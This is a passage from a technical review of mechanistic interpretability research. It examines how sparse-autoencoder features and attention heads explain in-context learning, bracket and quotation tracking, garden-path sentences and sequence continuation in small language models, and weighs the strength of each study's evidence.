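They then tested the connection between the two families by ablating the strongest detection features for each task, keeping the attention patterns fixed, and measuring the strongest execution features. For most tasks, the execution features became substantially less active. The connection was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. Like other tests with fixed attention patterns, this one can't show why an arrow attends to the example outputs. It also doesn't measure the effect on the model's answer.

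The circuits were also fairly specific to their tasks. When the researchers ablated one task's most important nodes until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, most other tasks were little affected. But some features may be common to few-shot prompts in general. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports several features that recur across four in-context tasks but are not among those selected for facts about cities and countries. With ReLU SAEs, no two tasks shared more than 13 per cent of their combined features, but the overlap was greater with two other types of SAE.

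### How much the heads had already shown

The execution features refine the earlier account, since they come from the task vector and correspond to parts of it. The detection features are harder to classify because they are active earlier in the prompt, on the examples themselves. Hendel and colleagues had separated learning a task from applying it, but placed both stages at the final arrow.

But Todd and colleagues had found that the important heads attend to the example outputs, so it was reasonable to expect task information there. Kharlapenko and colleagues also acknowledge a close precedent in *Label Words Are Anchors* (2023), where Lean Wang and colleagues found that the label words in text classification prompts collect information that the model later uses to answer.

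Finding different features at the outputs and the arrows does not prove that the model turns one kind of information into another. An attention head's value and output matrices change the direction of whatever they copy, so a dictionary could list "antonym pair completed" and "antonym comes next" as separate features even if the head had only moved the same task information to a new position.

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, by Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), is the closest comparison of the two accounts. They studied Gemma-2 2B, the successor to Kharlapenko and colleagues' model, on five tasks, four of them from Todd and colleagues' collection. They blocked routes between tokens by replacing the keys and values on each route with those from a prompt of random words. In the simplest circuit they tested, information can pass from each example's input to its own output, and from those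 outputs and the new input to the final separator (the equivalent of the last arrow).

Bakalova and colleagues also used Todd and colleagues' method to find the ten strongest function vector heads for each task. These heads mostly carry information from the example outputs, where detection features are active in Gemma-1, to the final separator, where execution features are active. They didn't train any dictionaries, so they couldn't check whether the heads activate execution features. One could test this in Gemma-1 by copying the heads' outputs from a valid prompt into one with mismatched examples and measuring the execution features.

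In their tests, replacing the information that travels along this route with information from other valid examples of the same task didn't hurt the model's performance, so the final separator doesn't depend on the particular words. Mismatched pairs such as "France" and "London" made the model fail on four of the five tasks, even though both words were of the right type. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept over 90 per cent of its accuracy.

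The example outputs therefore usually carry the relation between input and output, but it isn't clear that the detection features do. One of them is active on country names in ordinary news text, such as "Bulgaria" in "Bulgaria's president", where there is no input to relate the country to. This feature may represent only the type of output. Checking whether detection features stay active on mismatched examples would help settle this.

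The detection features are a refinement by this report's standard, because they describe some of the information at a step that studies of attention heads had already located. The ablation confirms that this information affects the execution features.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) shows for text classification that heads can also be divided by function without a dictionary. If the labels are "positive" and "negative", recognition heads push the model towards these two words, while learning heads push it towards the correct one. Induction heads overlap much more with recognition heads than with learning heads. This division differs from the one between detection and execution, because Yang and colleagues measure both kinds of head at the final position.

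### Examples that depend on earlier examples

Bakalova and colleagues' simplest circuit processes each example separately. It kept at least 85 per cent of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60 per cent on capitalising words and naming capital cities. Adding routes from earlier inputs to later inputs, or from earlier outputs to later outputs, raised this to at least 90 per cent on all five tasks. These routes carry information about the type of input or output, and sometimes about the task itself.

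The connections between examples matter more when some examples are ambiguous. For instance, "put → put" fits both changing a verb to the past tense and copying it. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model still gave the right past tense 95 per cent of the time, but the simplest circuit's accuracy fell from 93 per cent on normal prompts to 56 per cent.

The researchers tested how the model resolves the ambiguity by replacing the information that the final separator reads from the clear examples, such as "go → went", with information from a prompt in which every example was clear. Accuracy dropped drastically, even though the replacements were valid examples of the right task. The clear examples must therefore carry information about the ambiguous ones before them, which helps them outweigh the misleading evidence.

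Kharlapenko and colleagues couldn't have seen this step because they merged all the example outputs into a single position. The step also complicates a conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a task vector is a linear combination of the preceding examples. A weighted sum may still describe how the final position collects the information, but what "go → went" contributes depends on the examples before it.

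## How open brackets are tracked

In a few-shot prompt, a later example can change how an earlier one affects the model's prediction. A closing bracket can cancel an earlier token's effect altogether. For example, after "x = [1, 2]", the opening bracket should no longer make "]" a likely next token.

To close brackets correctly, a model needs to know whether one is open, what kind it is and how deeply the brackets are nested. For instance, "print(max([3, 5" should continue with "]" and then "))". Depth can matter even for a single prediction, because many tokenizers have separate tokens for ")", "))" and ")))", and the model has to choose between them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) defines the depth at token i as

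depth_i = o_i − c_i

where o_i and c_i are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to that token.

A program would normally track open brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing the top one at each closing bracket. The height of the stack is the nesting depth, and the top bracket is the next one to close. An attention head has no stack and can only take a weighted average of earlier tokens, so the question is how closely a model can approximate a stack using averages.

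### In-bracket features in GPT-2 Small

Ge and colleagues traced a small bracket circuit in GPT-2 Small. In the output of attention layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0), they found one feature that is active inside square brackets and another that is active inside round ones. Both are more active at deeper nesting, so they represent something about depth as well as the kind of bracket.

On texts of the form "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the square-bracket feature gets most of its activation from a feature in the first MLP layer that is active on "[". (The paper's text gives the source as the token "1", but this looks like a misprint, because the paragraph's heading and the figure's captions both refer to opening brackets.) A feature for "]" in the same MLP layer lowers the square-bracket feature's activation.

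On average, 83.8 per cent of the opening bracket's contribution passes through one attention head, 1.1. The rest must come through the other 11 heads in that layer. Head 1.1 attends to both "[" and "]" regardless of the current token. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to a constant bias term in the head, which matches the two bracket features. We can write the circuit roughly as

activation_i ≈ Σ_j A_ij s_j

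where A_ij is the head's attention from token i to token j, and s_j is positive if token j is "[", negative if it is "]" and zero otherwise.

### How a contribution can exceed 100 per cent

Ge and colleagues report that the opening-bracket feature supplies 104.1 per cent of the in-bracket feature's activation at "1", 102.6 per cent at "2" and 314.2 per cent at "3".

These percentages are of a net total, so they can exceed 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening brackets add 4.4 to the feature at "3" and everything else subtracts 3.0. The activation is 1.4, and the opening brackets supply about 314 per cent of it (4.4 / 1.4). At "1" and "2", no bracket has closed yet, so there is little to subtract and the percentages are close to 100. By "3", the inner "]" has cancelled much of what the opening brackets add.

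The percentages don't show how active the feature is. The 102.6 per cent at "2" could be a share of a much larger activation than the 104.1 per cent at "1", and it should be if the feature's activation rises with depth.

They also come from adding up contributions, not from an intervention. The circuit ends at the feature, and Ge and colleagues don't show that GPT-2 Small uses the feature to predict "]". This matters because trained networks can contain variables they don't use, as in earlier work that Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) cite in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

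### A count or a fading sum

Ge and colleagues compare the in-bracket features to a finite state automaton, a simple machine that would have one state for each depth. But the figure of 314.2 per cent doesn't fit an exact count. If every bracket had the same weight, the two opening brackets before "3" would add 2 and the closing one would subtract 1, so the opening brackets would supply 200 per cent of the total. The reported figure means that about 68 per cent of what the opening brackets add is cancelled, compared with half in an exact count.

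The "]" may have a stronger effect than a "[", or it may have more weight because it is closer to "3". The second explanation is supported by the figure's captions, according to which nearer opening brackets contribute more and attention to a "[" weakens as the text continues. The feature then looks more like a weighted sum in which more distant brackets count for less.

Suppose each bracket's weight falls by 8 per cent per token and each digit is one token. At "3", the "]" is one token back and has a weight of 0.92, the inner "[" has 0.78 and the outer "[" has 0.56. The total is 0.78 + 0.56 − 0.92 = 0.42, and the opening brackets supply about 320 per cent of it. This is close to the reported figure, but a stronger "]" would explain that figure just as well.

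To separate a count from a fading sum, one could keep the brackets the same and move the outer one further away:

| Text up to "3" | Depth | Fading sum |
|---|---|---|
| [1 1 1 [2] 3 | 1 | 0.42 |
| [1 1 1 … 1 [2] 3, with 26 ones | 1 | −0.06 |

A feature that counts open brackets would be equally active in both texts. If the feature instead computes a fading sum, it would be off in the longer text, even though the outer bracket is still open. Replacing the inner "[" and "]" with ordinary words would show how much of the drop comes from distance alone.

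With a fading sum of this kind, the feature might miss a bracket that is still open, but on balanced text, closed pairs shouldn't switch it on. In a closed pair, the "]" is always nearer to the current token than its "[", so the pair's net effect is negative. Ge and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Features that predict a closing parenthesis

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) earlier traced a circuit that ends closer to the model's output. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and chose a last-layer feature that is active on tokens inside parentheses. When they converted its direction into logits, the tokens it promoted most were all versions of a closing parenthesis.

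To find out what activates this feature, the researchers sampled 20 contexts in which its activation was between 50% and 100% of its maximum in their dataset. They then switched off the previous layer's features one at a time, reran the model, and ranked those features by how much the target feature's activation fell. They repeated this for the top-ranked features, layer by layer, to build a tree of causes. For example, if switching off an earlier feature lowers the target's activation from 6 to 2, the edge between them is strong, but if the activation falls only to 5.9, the edge is negligible.

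The edges therefore come from interventions in the original model, which is stronger evidence than Ge and colleagues offer for their circuit. But the method is slow because it doesn't estimate effects from gradients.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the earlier layers detect situations that come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and phrases. A model could learn these from the contents of parentheses. For example, "(1984" often continues with ")", and a feature for years in parentheses can predict that without tracking nesting depth.

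The evidence for the circuit that Hanna and colleagues describe as "parenthesis matching" is narrower than the name suggests. The target feature was strongly active in all 20 contexts, so they can't show whether it switches off after a parenthesis closes or how it responds to a second one. Many features in the tree also have similar meanings and similar directions from one layer to the next. Since each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, some edges may just reflect one signal persisting across layers.

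The dictionaries were also fairly inaccurate. Replacing the stream in layer 2 with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

### Quotation marks in a model with few connections

Researchers can avoid dictionaries by training a model whose own parts are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. During training, they set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron connected to few others.

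For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task when every other node is held at its average activation. A node is a single neuron, a single channel (coordinate) of a query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. They have no error nodes, because no activations have to be reconstructed.

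One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal in its key and the second's in its value. The query at the last token is constant, so the first neuron's signal leads the head to attend to the opening mark. The head then copies forward whether that mark is single or double.

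In this mechanism, the key encodes whether there is a bracket to close, and the value encodes the bracket's type. GPT-2 Small instead represents the type by which in-bracket feature is active.

The same arrangement may exist in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match the computations of an already trained, ordinary four-layer model, along with maps that translate activations between the two. On a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type to its single-mark value and carried the change over to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The researchers describe this work as preliminary, and they didn't repeat it for brackets.

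### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to choose "]" for a flat list and "]]" for a nested one. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit in three steps. First, the embedding of "[" marks each opening bracket. Next, a head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token so far and averages these marks. If o_j is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the result at token n is

d_n = (1/n) Σ_j o_j

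Finally, a head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. It uses d in its query and has an attention sink, a fixed term that takes up the head's attention when no other score is high enough. When d is large, the scores exceed the sink and the head promotes "]]".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head compares one score of 50 × d with a sink of 7.5. Its weight on the list is then e^(50d) / (e^(50d) + e^7.5), which gives:

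| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | d | Weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.92 | ]] |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | ] (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.70 | ]] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from the circuit and confirmed both. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with "]]". When a nested list was very long, the complete model predicted "]" instead of "]]". The researchers call this error context dilution, and it varies with the strength of the depth signal. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

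This is unusually good evidence for a circuit, both because the errors would be surprising if the model counted and because the tests change only the prompt, so the results can't be a by-product of ablation or of a feature's label. The result for ordinary models is suggestive but not conclusive, because other mechanisms could also get worse with length.

The value d is only loosely the nesting depth, though, because the circuit as described has no step that subtracts closing brackets. It would count three openings in "[[1, 2], [3", where the depth is two. GPT-2 Small's in-bracket feature does have such a step. Its head also attends to brackets in particular, so adding ordinary words should dilute the signal less than it would in an equal average over all tokens.

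In both models, the size of a single unit's activation carries information. Gao and colleagues tried replacing each node's activation with one of two values, on or off, and found that this doesn't work for some nodes. One node in the bracket circuit takes one value outside a list, another inside one list and a third inside two nested lists. Labeling this node "in brackets" would leave out the nesting depth.

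Gao and colleagues simplified the bracket circuit by hand, removing parts of layers 3 and 7 that seemed redundant and rescaling what was left. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, compared with 41 for the main parts of the quotation circuit. They acknowledge that holding other nodes at their averages is a weaker test than replacing them with arbitrary values from ordinary text. Their circuits often failed the stronger test in early experiments. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

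### Heads that match brackets

Studies of attention heads have found bracket mechanisms in several other models. *SMolLM* (2026) examines small language models that write molecules as text. Each model applies the same block of four heads eight times in a row. In the larger model, ablating one head on the first pass raised the rate of bracket errors by 23 percentage points but left other chemical errors at their usual level. Ablating it from the fourth pass on had no effect. In a smaller model, no head stood out in this way, and the heads that mattered most differed between training runs.

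Ji and colleagues identified a five-stage circuit of attention heads and MLP layers for nested brackets of four kinds in Pythia-1B, and tested it with interventions on new inputs. The model predicted the right closing bracket 59.5 per cent of the time, but 77 per cent of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually allowed at that point too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first at 86 per cent of positions. Pythia-1B therefore seems to identify the kind of the last open bracket more often than its accuracy suggests.

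A head's attention can follow the nesting of brackets without the head being responsible for correct answers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reports that the presence of one such type of head in small transformers correlates with following the nesting rule on unfamiliar inputs, but that ablating such a head made the models follow the rule more.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-2 Small, on prompts like "print(str(str(123", which needs ")))". All seven models were always right when one or two parentheses were open, but the four GPT-2 models were never right with four open.

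The researchers looked only at heads and neurons that write directly to the logits at the last token. They checked how often each one favoured the right token over the other three. In GPT-2 Small, 11 heads were right at least 70 per cent of the time for exactly one depth, one head for two depths, and none for more. A head in CodeLlama-7b, a model trained for code, was right almost every time at all four depths, slightly more often than the whole model. Scaling up the most reliable parts raised accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent in some models. Failures at greater depths therefore don't show that these models lack information about depth, since other parts can outweigh those that favour the right answer.

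Another CodeLlama head attends mainly to a parenthesis that is still open, which resembles reading the top of a stack. But these prompts contain no closed parentheses, so we can't tell whether the head would also attend to those.

Rai and colleagues studied the last step for round brackets in GPT-2 Small, while Ge and colleagues studied an early step for square brackets in the same model, so we can't compare their accounts directly. We would need a head-level account of the early step to tell whether the in-bracket features relabel or refine it. The features could be part of an added mechanism, but showing this would require an intervention that changes the model's answer.

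Such a test is possible because GPT-2 Small answers reliably at the first two depths. One could run "print(str(123", replace the output of attention layer 1 at the last token with its output on "print(123", and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "))" to ")". This would show, without relying on a dictionary, whether later layers use the depth information that layer 1 adds at that token.

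## Garden-path sentences and behaviours found by clustering

Researchers have also used features to explain behaviours for which nobody had drawn a head-level circuit. One is the processing of garden-path sentences, which readers first interpret one way and then have to reinterpret because of later words. In "After the woman moved the mail", most people take "the mail" to be what the woman moved. But if the next word is "was", as in "After the woman moved the mail was often late", then "the mail" must be the subject of a new clause, and the woman has moved house. A comma after "mail" would instead fit the first reading.

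Earlier studies had found attention heads that follow particular grammatical relations, but none that parse sentences in general. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2025) studied features instead. They asked whether models rely on syntax or on surface cues, whether they represent both readings of an ambiguous sentence at once, and whether they reuse the same features when answering questions about the finished sentence.

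### Three kinds of garden path

They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs from the same collections that Marks and colleagues used to study subject-verb agreement. They tested 24 sentences of each of three types, 72 in total. Each type leaves out something that would have prevented the confusion.

| What is missing | Linguists' label | Example | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
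| A comma after the verb | NP/Z | After the woman moved the mail | , | was |
| "That" | NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | . | was |
| "Who was" | MV/RR | The woman brought the mail | . | was |

The last two columns give the next token that Hanna and Mueller used to measure each reading. They also wrote two unambiguous versions of each sentence by changing the verb. For example, they replaced "signed" in "After the politician signed the bill" with "rejected", which requires an object, or "arrived", which can't take one. The changes moved both models' predictions in the expected direction. On the ambiguous sentences, both models favoured the first reading when the comma was missing and the second when "that" was missing. The researchers left the third type out of their main analyses because "." and "was" were both unlikely continuations.

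### Syntax and surface cues

They scored each feature by how much setting it to zero would change the difference between the two continuations' probabilities. In Pythia, 65 features passed the threshold for the missing-comma sentences and 155 for the missing-"that" sentences. They labelled all these features by hand.

Most of the features detect a particular word and are in the embeddings or the first two layers. Features in the higher layers detect subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses, and these distinguish the two readings. In the example, the opening clause ends at "mail" on the first reading and at "moved" on the second. One of the object features is also active on nouns after prepositions. Hanna and Mueller take this as a hint that Pythia has learned something like the accusative case, which many languages use for both kinds of noun.

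They conclude that the model uses syntactic features and also irrelevant cues, such as the presence of "the". The evidence for irrelevant cues is weaker than it looks, because the garden-path analysis, unlike the agreement analysis, has no second prompt to cancel out such features. It compares each feature with zero, so a feature for "the" can pass the threshold just because removing it damages the model's representation of the sentence, even if the model doesn't use the word to choose between readings.

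The circuits are also far from complete. Their faithfulness in Pythia is 0.20 for the missing-"that" sentences and 3.48 for the missing-comma sentences. In Gemma it is 0.07 and 0.23, with about 180 features in each circuit. Hanna and Mueller think the 3.48 probably means the circuit lacks many features that favour the first reading. Their formula also averages single-sentence ratios, which can inflate the score, as Kutsyk and colleagues found for agreement. Faithfulness close to 1 would have required many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

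### Forcing the other reading

To check the labels, they tried to reverse Pythia's preferences. At the last noun of each missing-comma sentence, they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object and clause-end features to zero. At the verb, they set the clause-end features to 2.0. In our example, later layers then receive features marking "moved" as the end of the clause and "mail" as a subject.

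Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. A similar intervention in the opposite direction made its predictions favour the first reading of the missing-"that" sentences. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The circuits came from only 24 sentences each, but the results were the same on a benchmark with about 7,950 sentences of each type.

This is good evidence that the features can affect the choice. It is less clear that they do so at their normal strength, because the syntactic features' average activations on these sentences were only 0.27 to 0.41. The test also can't distinguish a feature for subjects from one that means "a verb comes next", since both would make "was" more likely. Because the researchers changed all the groups at once, we don't know what the clause-end features contributed.

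The intervention also worked in Gemma, but reversing the model's preference between two continuations doesn't necessarily make the preferred one likely. On the missing-"that" sentences, the probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to 0.000000001. Hanna and Mueller think other continuations had probably become more likely than either.

### Both readings at once

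Pythia's circuits contain features for both readings. On the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active, so the researchers conclude that the model represents both readings at once.

The method for selecting features makes this result less surprising. A feature that is never active on these sentences scores zero and can't enter the circuit, so the circuit's features for the less likely reading had to be active on at least some of the sentences. It is more informative that such features exist and have enough influence to pass the threshold.

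A second test used probes, small networks trained to read grammatical relations from the residual stream. The probes estimated how likely the last noun was to be the verb's object and how likely the two were to be unrelated. They gave both readings moderate probability in every layer except the last, where they work poorly. However, they also gave some probability to the wrong reading of unambiguous sentences, so part of this may be the probes' own uncertainty.

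The probe does support the choice of features. Hanna and Mueller looked for the features that most affected the probe's output, and in layers 3 and 4 these included 35 to 45 per cent of the circuit's features. Randomly chosen features would have had almost no overlap with the circuit.

SAEs may also be poorly suited to sentences whose structure becomes clear only over several words. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that the standard training objective treats each token's activation as independent of the others. In the models they studied, the previous 500 tokens predicted up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation. Their proposed method separates this predictable part from what is new at the current token. They report that the predictable part correctly parses garden-path sentences, while existing SAEs have significant problems with them. Mueller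 is a co-author of both papers.

### Questions about the finished sentence

People often keep part of their first reading of a garden-path sentence after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many answer yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" A model might repair its first reading by using the old subject and object features to reach a new reading, or it might reanalyse the sentence and build new syntactic features.

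For each sentence, Hanna and Mueller wrote one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Pythia answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly, no better than chance, so they continued with Gemma, which scored 83.3 per cent on the missing-"that" sentences and 70.9 per cent on the missing-comma sentences. They then mapped circuits for answering the questions and compared them with the earlier ones. Of all the features in either circuit, 0 per cent were in both for missing "that" and 0.2 per cent for missing commas.

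Many of the most influential features in the new circuits promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of the "Yes" features were active on phrases such as "Of course". These influential features were not about sentence structure. Removing the old circuits' strongest features for either reading changed accuracy on the same type of sentence by at most about two percentage points. Hanna and Mueller therefore found no sign of repair, and no new syntactic features that would suggest reanalysis.

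The overlap is low partly because the two circuits produce different outputs. One outputs "was" or a punctuation mark, while the other outputs "Yes" or "No", so their later layers would differ even if both used the same information about the sentence. Both circuits also include only features above a threshold, and the earlier Gemma circuits account for less than a quarter of the model's preference.

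A newer study, Ding's *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026), found that models do keep using the first reading. Ding had models read a garden-path sentence followed by an unrelated fragment, such as "While the nurse washed", and measured whether they preferred "washed the baby," to "washed, the baby". Averaged over 22 models, the garden-path sentence roughly doubled the odds of the first option compared with control sentences that separate out the effects of the missing comma and the verb. This was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was the verb's object.

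Ding also located the source of the effect without a dictionary. A model can still use the activations it computed at "the deer", before it reached "ran", when it processes later words. When he replaced these activations, the effect almost disappeared in the two models he names, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters.

The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. A model's answer to a yes-or-no question may depend mostly on other cues, while the first reading still influences which structure the model predicts next. But given Ding's result, the low feature overlap in Gemma can't be taken as evidence that models discard their first reading.

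### Letting the text supply the behaviours

Hanna and Mueller chose a behaviour and collected sentences that show it. Marks and colleagues also tried to automate this step. They started with a large collection of text and kept the tokens that Pythia-70M correctly predicted with a probability of at least about 90 or 74 per cent, depending on the experiment.

They then removed simple cases of induction by discarding any example in which the last token and the answer had already appeared side by side. Otherwise, many of the confident predictions would have come from copying.

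Next, they described each remaining example by a vector based on what happens inside the model, trying several kinds, including activations, the estimated effects of features, and gradients. A gradient lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight in the model. If two examples have similar gradients, the same weight changes would improve both predictions, which suggests that the predictions depend on the same parts of the model.

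A standard algorithm then grouped similar examples into clusters. For gradients, it sorted 100,000 examples, after a random projection had shortened each vector to 30,000 numbers. For the other kinds of vector, it used 8,192 examples and measured similarity by the angle between two vectors:

similarity = 1 − arccos(c) / π

where c is the cosine of the angle. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.5.

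Finally, the researchers computed a feature circuit for each cluster, using the probability of the correct token as the measure. Because the texts share no template, they summed each feature's effects over all positions in a text, then averaged over the texts. The circuits therefore show which features matter, but not at which positions. The process produced thousands of circuits without human labels, though a person still has to inspect the features to learn what a circuit does.

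### A sequence that needs copying and counting

In one cluster, the model continues sequences. In a typical text, installation instructions list "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3", and the model predicts "4" after the next "Step". Marks and colleagues found two kinds of feature in the circuit, even though counting up by one looks like a single behaviour.

General succession features, in the output of attention layer 3, promote the next item after many numbers and letters. Narrow induction features each handle one item. For example, one responds to the pattern "A3 … A", where A can be any token, and promotes "3", "III" and "4". In the last layer, the strongest feature turns "3" into "4" in lists where every item starts with the same text.

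The model needs both kinds of feature to predict "4". At the final "Step", the current word is not a number, so the model first has to retrieve "3" from earlier in the text. Induction can do this because "3" followed an earlier "Step", but copying alone would predict "3" again. Succession turns the "3" into "4". The filter for copying doesn't remove such texts, because "Step" and "4" have not appeared together before.

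However, "Step" also came before "1" and "2", and the researchers don't explain how the model selects the most recent number. The narrow features for "A1 … A" and "A2 … A" might also be active, with "3" dominating because it is closer or because something suppresses the others.

### Two routes to "to"

In another cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb, as in "Reader bloggers are asked to". Here, too, the circuit contains two mechanisms:

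| What comes before "to" | Example |
|---|---|
| A verb, participle or adjective that "to" can follow directly | They were excited to |
| The object of a verb or preposition | They asked us to |

Both begin with features for verbs that often take such a phrase, such as "remember" and "require". A different set of features then handles each case, and both sets affect the output in the last layer without fully merging.

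The two clusters combine mechanisms in different ways. In "Step 3 … Step", induction and succession work together on the same prediction. In the cluster where the model predicts "to", the mechanisms are alternatives, and a given sentence may need only one. A circuit averaged over a whole cluster can't show this difference, so finding it requires reading the features and the texts.

The examples also suggest that one label is too narrow. A feature described as marking words before an infinitive is also active in "This infection leads to" and "According to", where "to" normally comes before a noun. The feature may just predict "to", whatever follows.

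### How the cluster circuits were evaluated

Marks and colleagues say that evaluating these clusters and circuits is an important open problem. Their evidence for the two examples consists of estimated effects, estimated connections between features, and labels assigned by inspection. They don't report faithfulness or completeness scores for either example, and they don't switch off one mechanism to see whether the other still works.

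"Sparse Feature Circuits" also tests this kind of circuit on a classifier built on Pythia to tell professors from nurses. The training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender. Its circuit had 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Switching these off raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. This shows that the method can find features that affect the classifier's predictions and that people can label usefully, but it doesn't show that a circuit with two groups of features contains two mechanisms.

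The number of mechanisms in a cluster also depends on where the algorithm draws its boundaries. With more clusters, it might have put "asked to" and "asked us to" in separate groups, and each would then have looked like one behaviour with one mechanism. A better test would switch off the features for objects and compare the two constructions. If the mechanisms are separate, the model should stop predicting "to" after "They asked us" but still predict it after "They were excited".

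### Successor heads

For sequences, there is independent evidence from attention heads. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn an item into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They passed each item through the first MLP layer and then through one head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that item:

logits = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E t)

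Here W_E turns the token t into its starting vector, W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices, and W_U turns the result into logits. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A successor head must succeed on more than half of a set of numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months and letters.

They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Head 9.1 of GPT-2 Small, examined in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), also fits the description. It gives the right successor for 90.63 per cent of number words, while the average across all heads is 2.97 per cent.

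The general succession features that Marks and colleagues found are therefore mostly a new description of a mechanism already known from attention heads. The evidence from heads is even stronger in one respect, because on all 64 numbered-list prompts that Gould and colleagues collected, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B made a larger direct contribution to the right answer than any other head. One prompt contains a footnote marked "[^2]" and then a new "[^", which the model should continue with "3". This is the same "A2 … A" pattern that the narrow induction features respond to.

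The successor-head account explains what the head does with a number it attends to, but not how it finds the right number. The narrow induction features could explain this, since they retrieve the number that followed the same text earlier. Induction was also already known from attention heads, so only its combination with succession is new. This combination could be an additional mechanism, but nobody has yet confirmed it with an intervention.

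Gould and colleagues also used features to study the successor head's input, training a small SAE on the first MLP layer's output for numbers and other ordered items in Pythia-1.4B. The most important features tended to represent a number's last digit. The feature for 2, for instance, is present in "2", "32" and "172", and they also report it in "twelve" and "February". This refines the head-level account by showing how one head can count up in several kinds of sequence.

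They checked this without the SAE by training a linear probe to read the last digit from numbers. The probe also gave the right value for 94 of 102 other items, such as months and Roman numerals. They then edited the head's input. Replacing the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the feature for 7 made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked 89 per cent of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. The edits didn't work for days or letters.

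Edits to a smaller digit also worked much less well, because the head favours later items in a sequence. The last-digit features don't have this bias, so the head must also use other information about the numbers.
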